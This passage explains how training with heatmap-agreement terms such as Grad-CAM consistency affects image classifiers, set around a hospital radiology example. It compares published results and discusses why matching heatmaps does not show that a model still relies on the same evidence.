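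Jiao and colleagues avoid gradient-based maps. They object that Grad-CAM maps may not show what the model uses, so two maps can agree even when the evidence differs. Their method divides an image into 16 regions and adds them one at a time to a black picture, always choosing the region that most supports the prediction, until the class probability reaches 0.7. They then transform the image, for example by flipping it, and penalise the model if the corresponding regions don't rank highest in the same order. The loss depends only on the model's outputs for partly blacked-out images, so it needs no second derivatives. Training with it used much less memory than CGC (38.9 GB) and took the same time (5.4 hours), although they applied the term in only one of every 20 training steps.

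This is also a stability term, because the list comes from the model being trained. The term raised the overlap between the regions selected before and after flipping from 0.14 to 0.27, while accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet fell from 93.6% to 93.3%.

Jiao and colleagues also reran Chen and colleagues' method on a vision transformer and measured its error on images with blur, noise and similar damage, the kind of robustness the hospital wants. On a relative scale where lower is better, the pretrained model scored 40.9, Chen and colleagues' method 50.6 and Jiao and colleagues' own method 38.8. The score for Chen and colleagues' method deserves some caution because it comes from a rival group, but it shows that robustness to attacks doesn't guarantee robustness to grain. CGC scored 39.0, so replacing gradient-based maps with the search made little difference here.

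### When the reference map should change

An agreement term treats the reference map as correct. If the hospital's original model relied on the text label in the corner of the scan, the term penalises the new model when its map no longer highlights the label. Suppose the labels in the new training set are in random places, so the robustness loss pushes the model to ignore them. The model may keep relying on the label, or it may stop relying on it while its map still highlights it. The radiologist couldn't tell from the heatmap which had happened.

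Using a different model as the reference doesn't remove the problem, because that model may also rely on spurious features. *Explainability-Guided Defense* (Wang, Nayyem and colleagues, 2026) uses a well-trained ResNet-50 to identify which parts of an image are relevant. If the classifier being trained gives a feature high attribution but the ResNet-50 doesn't support it, the method treats the feature as spurious and masks it in further training. A text label would pass this check if the ResNet-50 had learned to use it too.

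Filtering the images doesn't necessarily help either. Jiao and colleagues apply their term only to images where the model is correct and confident and the selected regions are small, but an image can meet all three conditions when the model relies on a text label that predicts the diagnosis.

The hospital would do better to test the reference model before matching its maps, by covering the label and seeing whether the predictions change. If they do, the hospital can exclude the label's cells from the distance or drop the affected scans from the agreement term. This works only for cues that someone has already thought of.

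### Why the test needs a different method

If a model is trained to raise a score, a high score is weak evidence that the model has improved in any other way. For example, when Jiao and colleagues located the evidence with the same search they had used in training, the share of images where it overlapped the object rose from 82.4% to 89.1%. But when they used Grad-ECLIP, which they hadn't used in training, the pointing-game score fell from 86.6% to 86.4%. They acknowledge that the gains carry over only partly.

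Using a different kind of score isn't always enough. The paper also reports a large gain in the insertion test, which adds the highlighted regions to a black image and measures how quickly the class probability rises. But the loss explicitly trains the model to be confident about partly blacked-out images, so the score could rise even if the maps became no more faithful.

Park and colleagues' check on other attribution methods is more convincing. They distilled VGG16 into a network with an eighth of the channels, with and without a version of the Grad-CAM term that drops random channels during training. Then they computed the pointing-game score for four attribution methods, three of which the training hadn't used.

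| Attribution method | Original (%) | Distilled, no term (%) | Distilled, with term (%) | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM (in the loss) | 80.2 | 67.3 | 79.1 | 92% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 65.5 | 53.4 | 64.1 | 88% |
| Relative attributing propagation | 69.5 | 56.9 | 65.7 | 70% |
| Excitation backpropagation | 74.8 | 66.3 | 71.2 | 58% |

All four methods regained more than half of what they had lost in distillation, so the term probably changed what the network responds to and not just its Grad-CAM maps. The method used in the loss improved most, as expected. However, these scores measure map quality, and the small network was also more accurate with the term. Park and colleagues warn that preserved maps can create a false sense of security.

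Whether Grad-CAM agreement is a circular test for the hospital depends on the claim being tested. If the radiologist only wants to know whether the heatmaps will look the same, agreement on scans not used in training is a direct test. It can't show that the model still uses the same evidence. Training can change a Grad-CAM map without changing any prediction, by adding the same amount to every class's weight on a channel. Matching maps of logit differences would prevent this, but not every other way of changing the maps while leaving predictions the same.

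To test the stronger claim, the hospital should fine-tune one copy with the term and one without, and compare both with the reference model using an attribution method and a score that weren't part of the loss. Occlusion is a good candidate for the method because it uses no gradients. The following numbers are invented.

| Agreement with the reference model | Without the term | With the term |
|---|---|---|
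| Grad-CAM, Pearson correlation (in the loss) | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion, IoU of the hottest 20% | 0.45 | 0.46 |

Here the term made the heatmaps look like the old ones but hardly affected which patches the model's output depends on. The copy without the term would mislead the radiologist less, because its heatmaps at least show that something has changed. If the occlusion score had risen to 0.60, the hospital would have some reason to think that the term also kept the model relying on the same evidence, and it could check this with a planted cue that was not used in the loss or in choosing $\lambda$.
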